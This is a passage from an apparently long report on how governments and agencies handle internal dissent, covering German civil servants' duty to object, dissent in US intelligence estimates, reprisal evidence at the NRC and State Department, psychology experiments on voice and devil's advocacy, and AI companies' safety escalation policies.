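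By September 2026 the government was encouraging ministers to take more legal risk. HM Treasury's *The Simplification and Agency of Government* (2026), a letter to all ministers, says they may go ahead with a policy when the legal risk is high, provided there is a tenable legal argument for it. An official who thinks a policy is probably unlawful, but can't call the argument for it untenable, now has less chance of stopping it.

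### The German duty to object

A German civil servant with the same worry would have a legal duty to raise it. Section 63 of the Federal Civil Service Act makes career civil servants personally responsible for the legality of their official actions. One who doubts that an order is lawful must follow two steps:

1. She takes her doubts to her immediate superior without delay.
2. If he maintains the order and she still has doubts, she takes them to the next superior up.

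If the higher superior confirms the order, the civil servant must carry it out, and the law releases her from responsibility for it. She can demand written confirmation. In an emergency that leaves no time to reach the higher superior, she must obey at once and is still released from responsibility. A similar law covers civil servants in the states and municipalities.

However, she must refuse if the act would violate human dignity, or if she can recognise that it would be an offence. A superior's signature doesn't protect her in those cases.

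In 2025, German federal police officers had to turn asylum seekers back at the Polish border. An officer who thought this broke European law could object, but if two superiors confirmed the order, she had to obey it unless she could see that it was a crime. In June 2025, a Berlin court ruled that the police had acted unlawfully in turning back three Somalis. The ruling resulted from the Somalis' lawsuit, not from an officer's objection. Interior Minister Alexander Dobrindt treated it as limited to those three and continued the practice.

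The confirmation changes who can face discipline or a claim for damages. This lowers the officer's personal risk and makes staying more comfortable, but it does not reduce the harm her work does to the people turned back.

Staying can also be easier to defend because she may be wrong about the law. Her superiors may have better legal advice, and if every officer applied her own reading, asylum seekers' treatment would depend on who was on duty. This argument for obeying is strongest when the people affected can quickly go to court. It is much weaker for arms exports or secret operations, where the victims are often abroad and may never find out what Germany did.

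Having to confirm an order in writing might make a superior reconsider it. It might also turn objecting into a ritual in which an official states her doubts, gets a signature and complies, much as George Ball's colleagues heard him out and then escalated the war in Vietnam. No national count of these objections seems to exist, so it's hard to know which outcome is more common. The procedure also gives no special standing to an objection that an order is lawful but foolish.

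### Dissent printed in an intelligence estimate

A National Intelligence Estimate states the joint judgement of the US intelligence agencies, and an agency that disagrees can have its dissent printed in it. The State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research (INR) did this in the October 2002 estimate on Iraq's weapons, less than six months before the American invasion.

Most agencies judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and, unless stopped, would probably have a bomb within the decade. INR accepted that Saddam Hussein wanted one and was making at least a limited effort, but wrote that the evidence did not add up to "a compelling case" for a comprehensive programme. The majority relied partly on Iraq's attempts to buy aluminium tubes, which it believed were for enriching uranium. INR agreed with Energy Department experts that the tubes were poorly suited to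 this, and thought they were more likely for artillery rockets. It also called reports that Iraq had sought uranium in Africa "highly dubious".

INR's main objection appeared in the key judgements at the front, but its comment on African uranium was in an annex. The Washington Post reported in 2004 that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read past the five-page summary. A White House official said in 2003 that neither President Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, his national security adviser, had read the whole document. An unclassified version released to the public mentioned that some specialists disagreed about the tubes, but left out INR's doubts about the nuclear programme as a whole.

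Wider reading might not have changed the decision. INR was alone in its overall view, since the Energy Department doubted that the tubes were for a nuclear programme but still thought Iraq was reviving one. INR also didn't dissent from the judgement that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, so someone who accepted everything it wrote could still have supported the war. The administration had also already committed itself in public, with Vice President Dick Cheney saying in August that there was "no doubt" Iraq had weapons of mass destruction.

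INR had more influence on a narrower question, the content of Secretary of State Colin Powell's February 2003 speech to the United Nations. Its analysts reviewed drafts and got a number of weak claims removed. The claim about aluminum tubes stayed in, though Powell acknowledged that experts disagreed about them. INR reported to Powell, and he could drop a claim without opposing the war.

The record became more valuable after the invasion. The government declassified the main passages in July 2003, and in 2004 American inspectors concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991 and had made no concerted effort to restart it. Investigators could see that one agency had reasoned better from much the same evidence, which would have been much harder if its objection had been made at a meeting and never recorded. Congress then required the agencies to use alternative analysis more.

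In an April 2025 memo, most US intelligence agencies judged that Venezuela's government was not directing the gang Tren de Aragua, contradicting President Trump's claim that it was. FBI analysts recorded a partial dissent closer to his view. The memo became public in May, and the director of national intelligence soon removed the two officials who ran the council that wrote it, accusing them of politicising intelligence. The right to record a dissent does little for analysts when their leaders object to the majority's finding.

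### Publicity, responsibility and the decision

| | Who sees the objection | Who answers for the decision | Effect on the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| British direction | Parliament and usually the public | The minister | All published cases went ahead; an unknown number of plans changed first |
| German objection | Two superiors, unless a court case reveals it | The superiors, except for recognisable offences and violations of human dignity | Unknown |
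| Dissent in a US estimate | Officials and members of Congress with access; sometimes the public later | Policymakers, as before | The 2002 dissent didn't prevent the war |

The British procedure puts the most pressure on the decision-maker, because a minister has to sign, and normally publish, an order to ignore her department's advice. The procedure would be hard to copy in the State Department, where secrecy often has a purpose. But the Secretary could sign a confidential statement that he had read a dissent and was going ahead, and send it to the chairs of the relevant committees, as Britain does with confidential directions. He would still be free to choose the policy, but he couldn't claim that nobody had warned him.

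The US intelligence procedure separates dissenters most clearly from a judgement they reject. An INR analyst who stayed in 2002 did not have to endorse the majority's nuclear claims or carry out the invasion. But diplomats in the same department had to defend the war to foreign governments, and Brady Kiesling, a diplomat at the embassy in Athens, resigned.

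## Surveys and reprisal rulings: what using a channel costs

Using a dissent channel can damage a career, but nobody knows how often it does. The surveys of users are tiny, and investigators have publicly confirmed only a few cases of reprisal. The officials at fault in those cases faced little punishment.

### The survey in which every dissenter reported harm

POGO reported in 2020 that every dissenter who answered one of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) surveys said that filing a Differing Professional Opinion had led to negative consequences. The agency surveyed people whose cases had closed between 2014 and 2016. It asked whether they had experienced a negative consequence, then listed eleven possibilities, including a poor appraisal, cancelled travel, verbal abuse by a manager and the cold shoulder from colleagues.

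The phrase "every dissenter" may refer to only one person. The NRC's *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) contains the agency's own study of reprisal, but officials blacked out the number of replies and the response rate. When the requester appealed, the NRC said that the pool of users was "very small" and that it had promised them anonymity.

By then someone had leaked the uncensored page to David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists, who had asked for it. Lochbaum (2018), in *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, reported that every result from 2016 was either 0% or 100%, as it would be if only one person had replied. Two or three people could have given identical answers to all eleven items, but this becomes less likely with each extra person. At a little over three filings a year, only about ten people can have received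 the survey.

An earlier round, in 2013, covered cases closed since 2005. Lochbaum inferred from percentages such as 11% and 22% that nine people had replied. This fits the NRC's 2014 assessment, for which nine of the 12 dissenters still at the agency answered a survey. All nine said that management had heard their views, seven called their management supportive, and six had received awards. A minority also believed that managers had reassigned them, excluded them from work or marked them down for dissenting.

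But the agency surveyed only people who had stayed. It had decided 24 cases by then. If each came from a different person, the survey missed 15 dissenters, and the share of all 24 who found management supportive could be anywhere from 29% to 92%. The missing dissenters would include anyone whom managers had driven out and anyone who had retired happily.

More people use the Non-Concurrence Process, which lets staff object to drafts, and their survey answers were more negative. According to Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014), 75% of respondents to the 2013 survey said they had received poor performance reviews after objecting. A smaller share reported this in the next survey. The NRC redacted the number of responses to both surveys.

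The agency's inspector general had already checked some of these complaints against personnel records in 2010. In several cases, the objector's rating fell right after the objection, but the auditors could not show that the objection was the cause. This is better evidence than a survey answer, but settling the question would require comparing objectors with similar colleagues who kept quiet, because every year some people's ratings fall for other reasons.

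Individual accounts illustrate the milder forms of reprisal. Raymond Gallucci, an NRC scientist who filed three opinions, wrote to the Washington Post in 2017 that he was missing out on projects and working groups in his own specialty. After one trip was refused, he reported the refusal to the inspector general as possible retaliation, but he said the office declined to investigate. Troy Pruett, a senior manager in one of the agency's regions, wrote after filing his own opinion that executives had compared such filings to "nuclear bombs". Pruett had little reason to invent this, and his account suggests that some leaders resented a process they officially encouraged.

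### What other staff expect to happen

Staff-wide surveys have far more respondents, but most of them have never used a formal channel. The NRC figures below come from the agency's reprisal study, and POGO reports the figure for the Federal Reserve, the US central bank.

| Staff and year | Statement | Share who agreed |
|---|---|---|
| NRC, 1994 | The climate is favourable for using the dissent process | 25% |
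| NRC, 1998 | It is safe to speak up | 45% |
| NRC, 2002 | Staff can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 37% |
| Federal Reserve, 2013 | It is safe to speak up and challenge things constructively | About a third |
| NRC, 2015 | It is safe to speak up | 77% |
| NRC, 2015 | Staff can take the truth up the chain of command without fear of reprisal | 64% |
| NRC, 2017 | Staff can raise concerns without fear of negative consequences | 69% |

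The NRC's staff became much less afraid between 1998 and 2009, though their survey answers changed little after that. Fewer than half of staff felt safe in 1998, when the agency's dissent process was already 18 years old, so a formal channel evidently wasn't enough to make most of them feel safe. The Federal Reserve's staff were more fearful in 2013 than the NRC's were in 2015. The Federal Reserve had no dissent channel outside the chain of command at the time, but the two institutions also differ in many other ways.

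In 2015, 20% of NRC staff said they had heard, within the past year, of someone who met a negative reaction after raising a differing view. Many of them could have heard about the same well-known incident, so the figure doesn't show what share of dissenters suffered. About 15% of staff were unwilling to use the formal processes, and 82% of those feared the consequences. Roughly half didn't know whether using one would hurt a career, which is reasonable because so few people have used them.

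These surveys probably miss some employees who fear reprisal. The response rate fell from 87% in 2009 to 70% in 2015, and someone who expects reprisal may not trust a promise of anonymity. In the agency's exit surveys between January 2014 and March 2017, 7% of respondents named fear of reprisal as a factor in their decision to leave. But by the time of the reprisal study, the agency had never asked its whole staff whether they had experienced reprisal.

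Less is known about diplomats. The State Department publishes no figures on how often Dissent Channel users feel that managers have punished them, and POGO could not tell whether the department collects any. AFSA's 2026 survey is evidence about diplomats' general morale, not about what happens to dissenters.

### What happened to the officials at fault

Arthur Purcell, the labour officer in Melbourne, won the clearest ruling. In the spring of 1977, soon after he began using the Dissent Channel, he received the lowest rating of his career. According to Kai Bird's article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, a new ambassador, Philip Alston, asked Washington to transfer Purcell. Purcell recalled Alston telling him that he had little chance of winning against an ambassador and his deputy. Purcell retired early at the end of the year but kept pursuing his case.

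In November 1978 the Foreign Service Grievance Board found that Purcell had used the channel properly and that officials had penalised him for it. The officer who rated him had cited three examples of faulty judgement. Few dissenters could count on finding an expert witness like Purcell's, who thought all three examples showed that Purcell had been right and that the rating officer had not understood Australian labour politics.

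The board removed the poor ratings from Purcell's file, but he had already retired, so this was of limited use to him. He had also asked for letters of reprimand. The board refused because neither Alston nor his predecessor was a career officer, so neither had a performance file that could hold a letter. POGO reports that the ambassador stayed in office for another three years.

In 1994 two officers at the embassy in Dublin used the channel to oppose a visa for the president of Sinn Féin, the political arm of the Provisional IRA. The State Department's inspector general later confirmed that the ambassador, Jean Kennedy Smith, who supported the visa, had retaliated against both officers. POGO dates this finding to 1995 but also says it came more than two years after the dissent, so 1996 seems more likely. Secretary of State Warren Christopher formally reprimanded Smith, but she kept her job,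 and the department never published the inspector general's report. The ban on reprisal protects dissenters even if they turn out to be wrong, as these two officers may have been, since the IRA declared a ceasefire later in 1994.

In 2019 the inspector general found that Brian Hook, while in charge of the channel, had removed Sahar Nowrouzzadeh, a career employee on his staff, for political reasons. Hook denies this. The case did not involve a dissent message; Nowrouzzadeh had asked Hook for help in 2017 after right-wing media attacked her. Talking Points Memo reported that he forwarded her email to political officials, who passed it to the White House and used it to question her loyalty. She lost her post three months early. By 2020 nobody had publicly disciplined Hook, and he was leading the department's work on Iran. While he ran the channel, the department declined to say whether he had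 ever acted against anyone who used it.

The public findings on the Dissent Channel itself therefore concern three people, in a period when staff sent about 400 messages. The true number must be higher, because the grievance board alone handled at least two other cases of interference with the channel in 1979 and 1980, and the inspector general doesn't record which reprisal complaints involve the channel. Two people made formal complaints, in 2014 and 2015, and the inspector general substantiated neither. They may have been mistaken, or right but unable to prove it.

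At the NRC, the reprisal study found about five reports of reprisal in three years, a period in which staff used the two formal processes roughly 55 times. Even if every report came from a user, that is about one for every 11 uses. But the study also suggested reasons victims might not complain, including that the inspector general could hand a complaint back to the managers accused in it. Lawrence Criscione's experience in 2012 probably discouraged complaints too. After he sent Congress his report on the danger from a dam, the inspector general referred him to the Justice Department for suspected computer fraud. Prosecutors declined to bring a case, and Criscione kept his job.

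### How promotion can hide reprisal

The Foreign Service dismisses officers who are not promoted within a set time. Promotion depends partly on getting good assignments, and diplomats told POGO that the competition for these is opaque and subjective. A manager can punish a dissenter by not recommending her for a post. Joseph Cassidy, who challenged the embassy's strategy in Iraq, told POGO that this gives managers plenty of opportunity for "stealthy retaliation".

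A small disadvantage in each year's promotion decision can add up. Suppose an officer has a 20% chance of promotion each year and must leave if she has not been promoted after eight years. Her chance of having to leave is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. If a reputation for disloyalty cuts her yearly chance of promotion to 15%, that risk rises to 0.85⁸, or about 27%. These numbers are illustrative, but reprisal could end a career this way without leaving evidence. In any one year she would probably have missed promotion anyway, and no investigator could tell that her chance had been 15% rather than 20%.

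Because of the same uncertainty, a dissenter who misses a promotion may wrongly blame the dissent message. Most officers who miss a promotion have never sent one. The board in Purcell's case described his personality as "angular" and noted that some supervisors had found him stubborn and self-righteous, but it still ruled that he had been penalized for using the channel.

### Why the legal protection is untested

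Two parts of federal whistleblower law might protect a dissenter. One covers people who disclose illegality, gross waste or danger, so it excludes most policy disagreements. The other covers anyone who exercises an "appeal, complaint, or grievance right" granted by a law, rule or regulation. The Office of Special Counsel was referring to this second part when it told POGO that protection for using a dissent channel was "untested".

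A dissenter's lawyer could argue that the Foreign Affairs Manual is a rule and that a dissent message is a kind of complaint. The department could reply that the clause has usually applied to formal grievances and legal appeals, in which people seek a remedy for themselves, while a dissenter wants a different policy. Both readings seem plausible. A test case would need someone who was punished for using a channel, can show it, and is willing to litigate for years. There are only about nine dissent messages a year, so such a case may not arise for a long time.

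If the clause does apply, the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, could enforce the ban on reprisal. A 2017 law would also require discipline for the official responsible. Ambassadors like Alston and Smith could then face more than a letter. POGO has asked Congress to amend the law to settle whether the clause applies.

NRC staff have somewhat firmer protection because their union's contract forbids retaliation against anyone who uses either dissent process and lets the employees it covers file a grievance. Their protection under the law is unclear, though. In 2017 the agency removed a nuclear whistleblower statute from its staff training because lawyers had not settled whether it protected the agency's own employees.

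### Users who came through unharmed

Bethany Milton, the main drafter of the 2017 message against the travel ban, told POGO that she never felt anyone had retaliated against her. She had about a thousand co-signers and much press attention, which probably made her harder to punish. She also knew one person who she believed did suffer retaliation. That person retired quietly instead of fighting it, and so would not appear in any count of complaints.

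Some dissenters have prospered. David Holmes, who dissented over Afghanistan and Pakistan, was running the political section of the embassy in Kyiv by 2019. Boyatt became an ambassador after losing his post over Cyprus. But successful people are easier to find and readier to talk, and dissenters whose careers stalled may have left unnoticed.

Awards are weak evidence that dissent is safe, because the best-known ones come from AFSA, which has no say over promotions. Allen "Tex" Harris reported on human rights abuses in Argentina in 1977, antagonised his ambassador and eventually resorted to the Dissent Channel. He received extremely poor ratings and had not been promoted again by 1984, when AFSA honoured him for his courage as a diplomat. Awards from management are stronger evidence. The NRC gave awards to six of its nine respondents, and NASA's engineering directorate gives a cash prize to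 people who dissent to protect the integrity of their work. Even so, only 58% of NRC staff in 2015 thought the agency gave people positive recognition for raising concerns.

The people who use channels are also atypical. Many are unusually confident, close to retirement or already on bad terms with a supervisor. The first two groups may suffer less than an average officer would, and the third may suffer more, partly for reasons unrelated to the dissent. Nobody has enough data to say which bias is larger.

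### The climate in 2025 and 2026

Nearly all this evidence comes from years when career officials could expect to keep their jobs. The State Department has since laid off staff and introduced a "fidelity" criterion, and AFSA has lost its union status. A manager who wants to get rid of a dissenter now has more ways to do it, and AFSA is less able to oppose it.

The clearest punishment for dissent in 2025 fell on people who objected in public. The Environmental Protection Agency put about 140 signers of that summer's declaration on leave within days, and later fired several. Going public was already risky. In 2011 the diplomat Peter Van Buren published a book criticizing the rebuilding of Iraq after the State Department missed its own deadline for reviewing the draft. The department then suspended his security clearance, barred him from its headquarters and nearly fired him, which he considered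 retaliation. He resigned in 2012.

A confidential message is probably still safer than a public letter, if only because fewer people know who wrote it. But officials willing to punish open critics may not respect a rule that protects confidential dissent, and past dissenters mostly served under leaders who at least claimed to welcome disagreement, so a diplomat should assume her risk is higher than the older cases suggest. She may not learn how much higher for some time. The Dublin officers waited more than two years for a finding, so rulings on reprisals that took place in 2025 could easily arrive in 2027 or later.

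## Experiments on being heard without influence

Psychologists have found in many experiments that people tend to judge a decision fairer if they had a chance to speak about it, even when speaking could not have changed it. This is the best evidence that a dissent channel could keep objectors content without changing policy, but people may resent a hearing they think was a sham. In other experiments, a sincere dissenter improved the thinking of people who disagreed with her, which favours the view that dissent channels can influence policy.

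### Why a hearing can calm people

The psychologist Robert Folger borrowed the term "voice" from Hirschman for an experiment published in 1977. Participants worked for pay that someone else divided unfairly. Some could tell that person what division they thought was fair, and others could not. Those who could give their opinion tended to think they were treated more fairly, although they were still underpaid.

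They may simply have hoped that speaking up would get them more money. Lind, Kanfer and Earley (1990) tested this with 179 undergraduates, who had to meet a goal on a work task. The experimenter asked some students for their views before setting the goal, asked others only after setting it, and didn't ask the rest. Students who spoke beforehand rated the process fairest, but those who spoke too late to change the goal still rated it fairer than those who never spoke did. Feeling in control explained only part of the difference between the groups. So people seem to value a hearing partly for its own sake, perhaps because it is a sign of respect.

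A diplomat who objects to a settled policy is in much the same position as the students who spoke too late. If she reacts as they did, a courteous reply could leave her feeling better about the department while the policy continues.

A dissent channel might reassure even people who never use it. In *Action or opportunity*, a laboratory experiment with 100 undergraduates, having the opportunity to speak predicted how fair participants thought the process was, but speaking did not. Participants were also more likely to speak if they thought it would make a difference. A channel with no influence could therefore lose most of its users and still reassure everyone else that they could object.

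*Self Appraisal 'Voice' and Perceptions of Justice* (2003) reports two studies in which participants assessed their own written work after researchers promised them different amounts of influence over the final evaluation. The more they appreciated the chance to give their view, the fairer they thought the process was. This correlation is weaker evidence than the 1990 experiment because the same people reported both feelings, and somebody already in a good mood might have rated both highly.

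Fair treatment seems to matter most to people who lose. Brockner and Wiesenfeld's *An integrative framework* (1996) reviewed 45 groups of participants and found that the fairness of a procedure affected people's reactions more when the outcome was bad. Most dissenters lose, so a department that wants to keep them has good reason to treat them politely.

However, losers don't necessarily come to like the decision. Tyler, Rasinski and McGraw found in 1985 that the fairness of an outcome explained almost twice as much of people's satisfaction with it as the fairness of the procedure did. Procedures have more effect on attitudes to leaders and institutions. A diplomat might therefore trust the Secretary more after a fair hearing and still think his policy disastrous, and that trust could be enough to keep her in her post. Colquitt, Conlon and colleagues pooled 183 studies of fairness in organisations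 and found that employees who thought procedures were fair tended to be more committed to their employer and less inclined to leave, though these are mostly correlations.

Having a say can also make people too hopeful. Hildreth, Moore and Blader found in 2014 that people who had a say became more confident of getting what they wanted, even when their opponents had a say too. This could distort decisions about whether to resign. Suppose a diplomat has a 2% chance of changing a policy through the channel, but being able to use it makes her think the chance is 10%. If she needs more than a 5% chance to justify staying, she would stay when, by her own standards, she should resign.

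### When an ignored objection makes things worse

Folger and three colleagues found the opposite in 1979. Having a say made underpaid participants less satisfied if they learned that their peers also thought the pay was unfair. Researchers call this the frustration effect. Someone who speaks and loses can usually tell herself that the decision-maker had a reasonable case, but this is harder when her peers agree with her.

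Confidentiality may therefore help a dissent channel calm its users. A diplomat who writes alone and receives a reply that few colleagues see may never learn how many of them agree with her. The 700 people who signed the USAID message knew that others agreed with them, so a polite reply would probably have done less to satisfy them.

Repeated refusals may have a similar effect. One refusal is consistent with an honest disagreement, but after several a person may conclude that nobody was listening. Organisational researchers call it "pseudo voice" when managers ask for views they don't intend to consider, and suggest that it could work for a single decision but is unlikely to keep working. Dissent channels can survive for decades with little visible influence, perhaps because most officials who use one probably do so only once, so few learn from repeated disappointment. They can still learn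 from colleagues, like the East Asia officer who called the Dissent Channel "a crock".

A survey at a Dutch healthcare organisation tested whether pseudo voice makes people speak less. Of 325 employees invited, 137 rated, on seven-point scales, how much say they had, whether their manager disregarded their input, how often they spoke up and how much conflict there was in their team. Employees who had more say generally spoke up more, but this link was weaker among those who felt disregarded (interaction coefficient −0.21). Employees who spoke up less also reported more conflict (coefficient −0.29).

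The researchers concluded that pseudo voice leads staff to withhold their views and quarrel more with one another, but their data support a weaker claim. Among employees who felt disregarded to an average degree, each extra point for having a say went with 0.30 points more speaking up. If the researchers calculated their coefficients in the usual way, the figure was about 0.14 for employees who felt disregarded to a degree one standard deviation above the average. Having a say therefore still went with more speaking up in that group, though about half as much, and it may have gone with less only among the few who felt most disregarded. The survey also took place at one time, so it can't show what caused what. Conflict in a team could make people keep quiet, or managers could find it easier to overlook quiet people.

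The researchers also surveyed 14 managers, who admitted to disregarding staff somewhat more than staff suspected (an average score of 2.50 against 2.08). The comparison is shaky with so few managers. But if it is right, leaders can ignore staff to some extent without staff noticing, which the safety-valve account requires.

Being heard can therefore calm or frustrate an objector, depending largely on whether she believes somebody considered her view. The Dutch researchers advised managers to show staff how they had used their input. The substantive reply that the State Department must send could do this, but a reply that only restates the policy may convince the dissenter that nobody read her argument. The recipient of the objection can matter too, since *When Will Grievants Desire Voice?* (2000) found in two laboratory studies that people's motivation to voice a grievance varied with the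 characteristics of the authority who would hear it.

### How a dissenter changes other people's thinking

Besides calming the objector, a hearing may make the listeners think harder. Psychologists asked 135 groups of three people to choose the best of four job candidates, and gave each member different information. Nobody could identify the best candidate without learning what the others knew. Groups whose members all began with the same wrong preference hardly ever found the right answer. Groups that began by disagreeing did much better, even when nobody initially preferred the best candidate.

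Embassies and Washington often have different information, as the groups in the experiment did. In 1971 the officers in Dhaka knew about the killings in detail, while Kissinger knew that Pakistan's ruler was carrying messages to China. But the groups could talk until they had combined what they knew. A dissent message gives Washington the embassy's information, and its author may learn little in return.

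Charlan Nemeth, a psychologist at Berkeley, studied what happens when the dissenter may be wrong. Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes two of her experiments. In one, participants sat behind partitions in groups of four and discussed a personal injury case by computer. They had to agree on compensation for pain and suffering, and each initially favoured less than $150,000. But the messages each participant saw from the other three members were scripted. Two members always agreed with the participant. The third either agreed too, argued sincerely for a high award, or argued for one as a devil's advocate at the experimenter's request. The sincere dissenter and the devil's advocate used identical words.

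Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. Those who had faced a sincere dissenter produced more ideas of their own and considered both sides, while those who had faced a devil's advocate produced more arguments for the view they already held. The devil's advocate exercise seems to have made participants more certain of their view, although it was meant to make them question it.

Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, tested whether a devil's advocate helps more when people know what the advocate really believes. Groups discussed a management problem for eight rounds while an accomplice typed scripted objections. The accomplice was either a sincere dissenter or one of three kinds of devil's advocate: one whose own opinion nobody knew, one known to disagree with the assigned position, and one known to agree with it. Participants then listed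 as many solutions as they could.

Only the sincere dissenter led people to produce more solutions and more creative ones. The three devil's advocates were no more effective than one another. This is surprising because one of them believed the position she was assigned, and everyone knew it. She made the same argument as the sincere dissenter, except that the experimenter had asked her to make it. Nemeth suggests that people engage less with someone playing a role because they can't change her mind, and that a role-player doesn't show the courage of a real dissenter.

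If this applies to government, a dissent message could be useful even when its author is mistaken, because it might prompt the Secretary's staff to consider options they had overlooked. But Nemeth measured thoughts and proposed solutions, and someone who thinks of several good alternatives can still keep the policy.

### Whether a dissent message counts as sincere

A dissent message has the main features of sincere dissent. Its author volunteers the objection, normally believes it, and takes some risk by sending it. But it lacks the repeated exchanges of Nemeth's experiment. Nemeth thinks persistence helps make a dissenter effective, and a diplomat who sends one message and waits two months for a reply can't show much persistence.

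Leaders can also turn a sincere dissenter into something like an assigned one, as George Ball's colleagues did during the Vietnam War. Ball resembled the advocate in the 2001 experiment who believed her own argument, but whose sincerity made no difference once she had the role. That comparison is about the closest the experiments come to testing Thomson's argument about domesticated dissenters. A channel that officials see as the routine source of dissent might weaken a message in the same way, though no experiment has tested that.

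Assigned opposition still seems better than none. Schwenk (1990) pooled studies of structured opposition and found that groups with a devil's advocate made better decisions than those given only an expert's recommendation. *Devil′s advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (Valacich and Schwenk) reports that past research found the same benefit for dialectical inquiry, in which someone criticises the original plan and argues for a full counterproposal. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) tested fast-rising middle managers instead of students, and again both methods led to better decisions than seeking consensus.

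These results conflict with Nemeth's less than they seem to. Schwenk compared a devil's advocate with no opposition, while Nemeth mainly compared one with a sincere dissenter. They also measured different things. A devil's advocate might improve a group's decision by exposing a flaw in the plan without making anybody more creative afterwards.

Combining real disagreement with an assigned devil's advocate may work best when leaders are already committed to a failing policy. In *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey had groups of three allocate money between two alternatives over several rounds. Some groups contained people who really disagreed, and some had a member play devil's advocate. Groups with both were less inclined to keep backing a losing choice.

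The State Department could try something similar by asking an official outside the responsible bureau to argue the dissenter's case when leaders meet to discuss it. An advocate might not have saved the junior officers' proposal on the Khmer Rouge seat, but someone would at least have answered the East Asia bureau when it lobbied Vance.

It may also help to make a policy's supporters write the case against it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth describes an investment firm where, after choosing a stock, staff spend several days writing pages on why the choice is wrong and then answer questions about them. She thinks this comes close to authentic dissent because the writers change their own thinking. If so, a diplomat's dissent message may sharpen her own thinking more than her readers'. Policy Planning could ask the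 responsible bureau to write such a memo before the bureau helps with the reply. But this evidence comes from one firm, with no randomized comparison.

Timing could also matter. Mellody predicts in *Whether groups values agreement or dissent depends on the strength of consensus* that groups want agreement when a consensus is just forming, dissent when it is moderate, and agreement again when it is strong. Dissent messages usually arrive late, after ordinary arguments have failed. According to this theory, that is when leaders least want to hear them.

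### From students to officials with careers at stake

Laboratory studies can separate causes that researchers cannot separate in a real department. Nemeth could keep an argument's wording the same and vary only whether the speaker had volunteered it, which no historian can do with George Ball's dissent. The experiments are therefore good evidence that, under at least some conditions, giving people a hearing can calm them and sincere dissent can stimulate thought.

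These experiments are much weaker evidence of how large the effects would be among diplomats. Students in a short experiment have little at stake and no past decisions to defend. A Secretary of State who has publicly supported a policy for two years has a strong reason to resist a dissenter's argument. Nemeth's participants may therefore have been easier to influence than he would be.

The calming effect may also be weaker among diplomats who are thinking of resigning, because many of them have moral objections. Linda Skitka and Elizabeth Mullen studied American opinion in 2000 about Elián González, a Cuban boy whose relatives in Miami were fighting his return to his father. People with strong moral views on the case judged its outcome mainly by whether it matched those views, and their earlier opinions of the authorities' fairness made little difference. Similarly, a respectful reply may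 do less to placate a diplomat who thinks her government is helping to kill civilians than one who thinks a trade policy is unwise.

The calming effect of being heard may also fade with time. Researchers usually ask students how fair a process was soon after it ends, while a diplomat has to keep working under the policy for months or years. But she has probably given much of her life to the Foreign Service and may want to believe it treated her fairly, which could make the effect last longer.

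The experiments also understate how much dissent can hurt the dissenter. Popular Science's *Does playing devil’s advocate do more harm than good?* reports a 2014 experiment in which people who gave others negative feedback felt their sense of belonging was threatened, even though they had been assigned to give it. A diplomat who criticises her colleagues' policy on her own initiative has more reason to feel this way, and she has to keep working with them.

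A dissenting official can guard against mistaking a good hearing for influence by deciding, before she sends her message, what would count as success. She might write down that she expects the department, within three months, to suspend a particular arms shipment or at least answer her evidence about how the weapons are being used. If the reply only thanks her for her courage, she can judge it against those expectations rather than by how it makes her feel.

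## Internal safety escalation rules at AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an internal escalation route, which lets employees take a safety concern past their own manager to executives, a board or a regulator. Both companies promise to investigate some kinds of rule-breaking. But if an employee thinks a lawful decision is reckless, at most someone reviews her concern or passes on her comments, and nobody has to decide whether she is right.

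Suppose a researcher tests new AI models for dangerous abilities and thinks her company shouldn't release the next one because it is too good at hacking. She might have any of these reasons:

- Rule-breaking: the company skipped a test that its own safety policy required.
- Danger: the company ran every test, but she thinks criminals could use the model to cause many deaths.
- Disagreement: she doesn't expect this model to cause a disaster, but thinks releasing it will push rivals to release theirs with less testing.

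Reporting rule-breaking or danger is whistleblowing. The argument about rivals is closer to what diplomats send through the Dissent Channel.

### What staff asked for in 2024

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* reprinted it. The signers argued that ordinary whistleblower protection was not enough because it focuses on illegal activity, and governments had not yet regulated many of the risks that worried them. They asked the companies to:

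1. stop using contracts that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and stop threatening the pay of people who criticise it;
2. set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
3. let staff raise concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets;
4. refrain from retaliating against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

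The following month, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, a group of whistleblowers told the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalised workers for raising concerns with federal regulators.

OpenAI and Anthropic staff can now report anonymously inside their companies, but neither company's published rules include the independent expert body. OpenAI still forbids current and former staff to reveal trade secrets except in legally protected disclosures, according to a statement accompanying its current policy (OpenAI, 2026), so it has not accepted the fourth request.

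### OpenAI investigates misconduct but only reviews safety concerns

In October 2024, OpenAI (2024) made public a policy that told staff they had a responsibility to report misconduct. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* criticised it for giving few details about protection and for sending reports through the legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf. The version that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January 2026 has a separate process for safety concerns, run by the compliance team. Employees, interns and contractors can use this process, anonymously if they wish.

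If someone reports misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days. It checks the investigators for conflicts of interest, gathers documents, interviews those involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke the law or company policy. It normally sends an update within 30 days.

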